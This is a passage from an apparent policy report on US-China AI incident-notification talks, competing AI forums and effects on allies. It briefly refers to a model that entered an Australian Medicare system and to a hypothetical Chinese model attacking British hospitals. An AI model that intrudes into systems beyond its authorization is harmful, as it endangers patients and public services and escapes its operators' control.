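In principle he is right, since two countries can compete over chips and still warn each other of accidents. The chip limits may help safety if they preserve a lead that American companies use for testing. But they could also persuade Chinese leaders that American talk of shared risk is a way to slow China down. American restrictions go back to at least 2019, when, according to Asia Times, the United States stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines.

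Another problem is that the same officials negotiate tariffs, rare earths, chips and AI incidents, so a dispute over one subject could interrupt talks on the others. A technical team that stayed in contact during trade disputes would make the channel more dependable. China has at least said it wants the exchanges to continue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

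### Competing international forums

The two governments are building separate groups of partners while they talk to each other. Tanner and colleagues describe the main forums as of summer 2026.

| Forum | Leader | Participants | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July | Help with building AI skills and industries |
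| Pax Silica | United States | 24 signatories | Supply chains for chips, AI and minerals |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | United Nations | All 193 member states | Opportunities, access, safety and human rights |

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. China presents it as a way for other countries to develop their own AI, rather than as an exclusive club. Participants in the July discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and described the organization as mostly about appearances. They thought China had done more for developing countries by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy.

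They also criticized Pax Silica, which had no public plan and modest funding relative to its ambitions. Some worried that the two groups together would push countries to choose a side. The draft American letter warned countries against joining both, which suggests the worry was reasonable.

The UN dialogue includes both countries but is weaker. Its first session took place in Geneva in July, and its mandate covers only one more, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak about economic growth and AI adoption. In written submissions before the session, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This gives China an advantage because it offers that help. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific problems, such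 as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

### How the talks affect American allies

Allies benefit if the two countries with the most powerful AI avoid a crisis, but a channel between the United States and China does not guarantee that anyone will warn Britain, Japan or Australia. If a Chinese model attacked British hospitals, the announced agreement would not require China to tell Britain, and the United States has not publicly committed to passing on a Chinese alert. The channel would not have covered the Medicare case, because an American company's model had entered an Australian system.

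The United States could fix part of this problem without China's help. It could send relevant alerts to Britain, Canada and Australia through the Five Eyes alliance, and agree on a similar route for Japan, South Korea and the EU. It would need to tell China of this plan in advance. Otherwise Chinese officials might send less information, or feel that the Americans had broken a confidence.

Any exchange of test practices would also affect allies. AISI built the network that the American centre used to test Kimi K3, so American officials might need British consent before explaining the network to Chinese testers. Consulting AISI early would reduce the risk of revealing too much and bring in the institute with the most experience of such tests.

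After Washington cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in June, many Pax Silica signatories wanted assurances that they would keep access to American models, and some companies turned to Chinese models that were cheaper or easier to get. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argues that Chinese models can spread without being better than American ones, as long as they are useful and available. If Chinese models keep spreading, they will be involved in more incidents in allied countries, and those governments will have a stronger reason to seek their own alert channels with Beijing.
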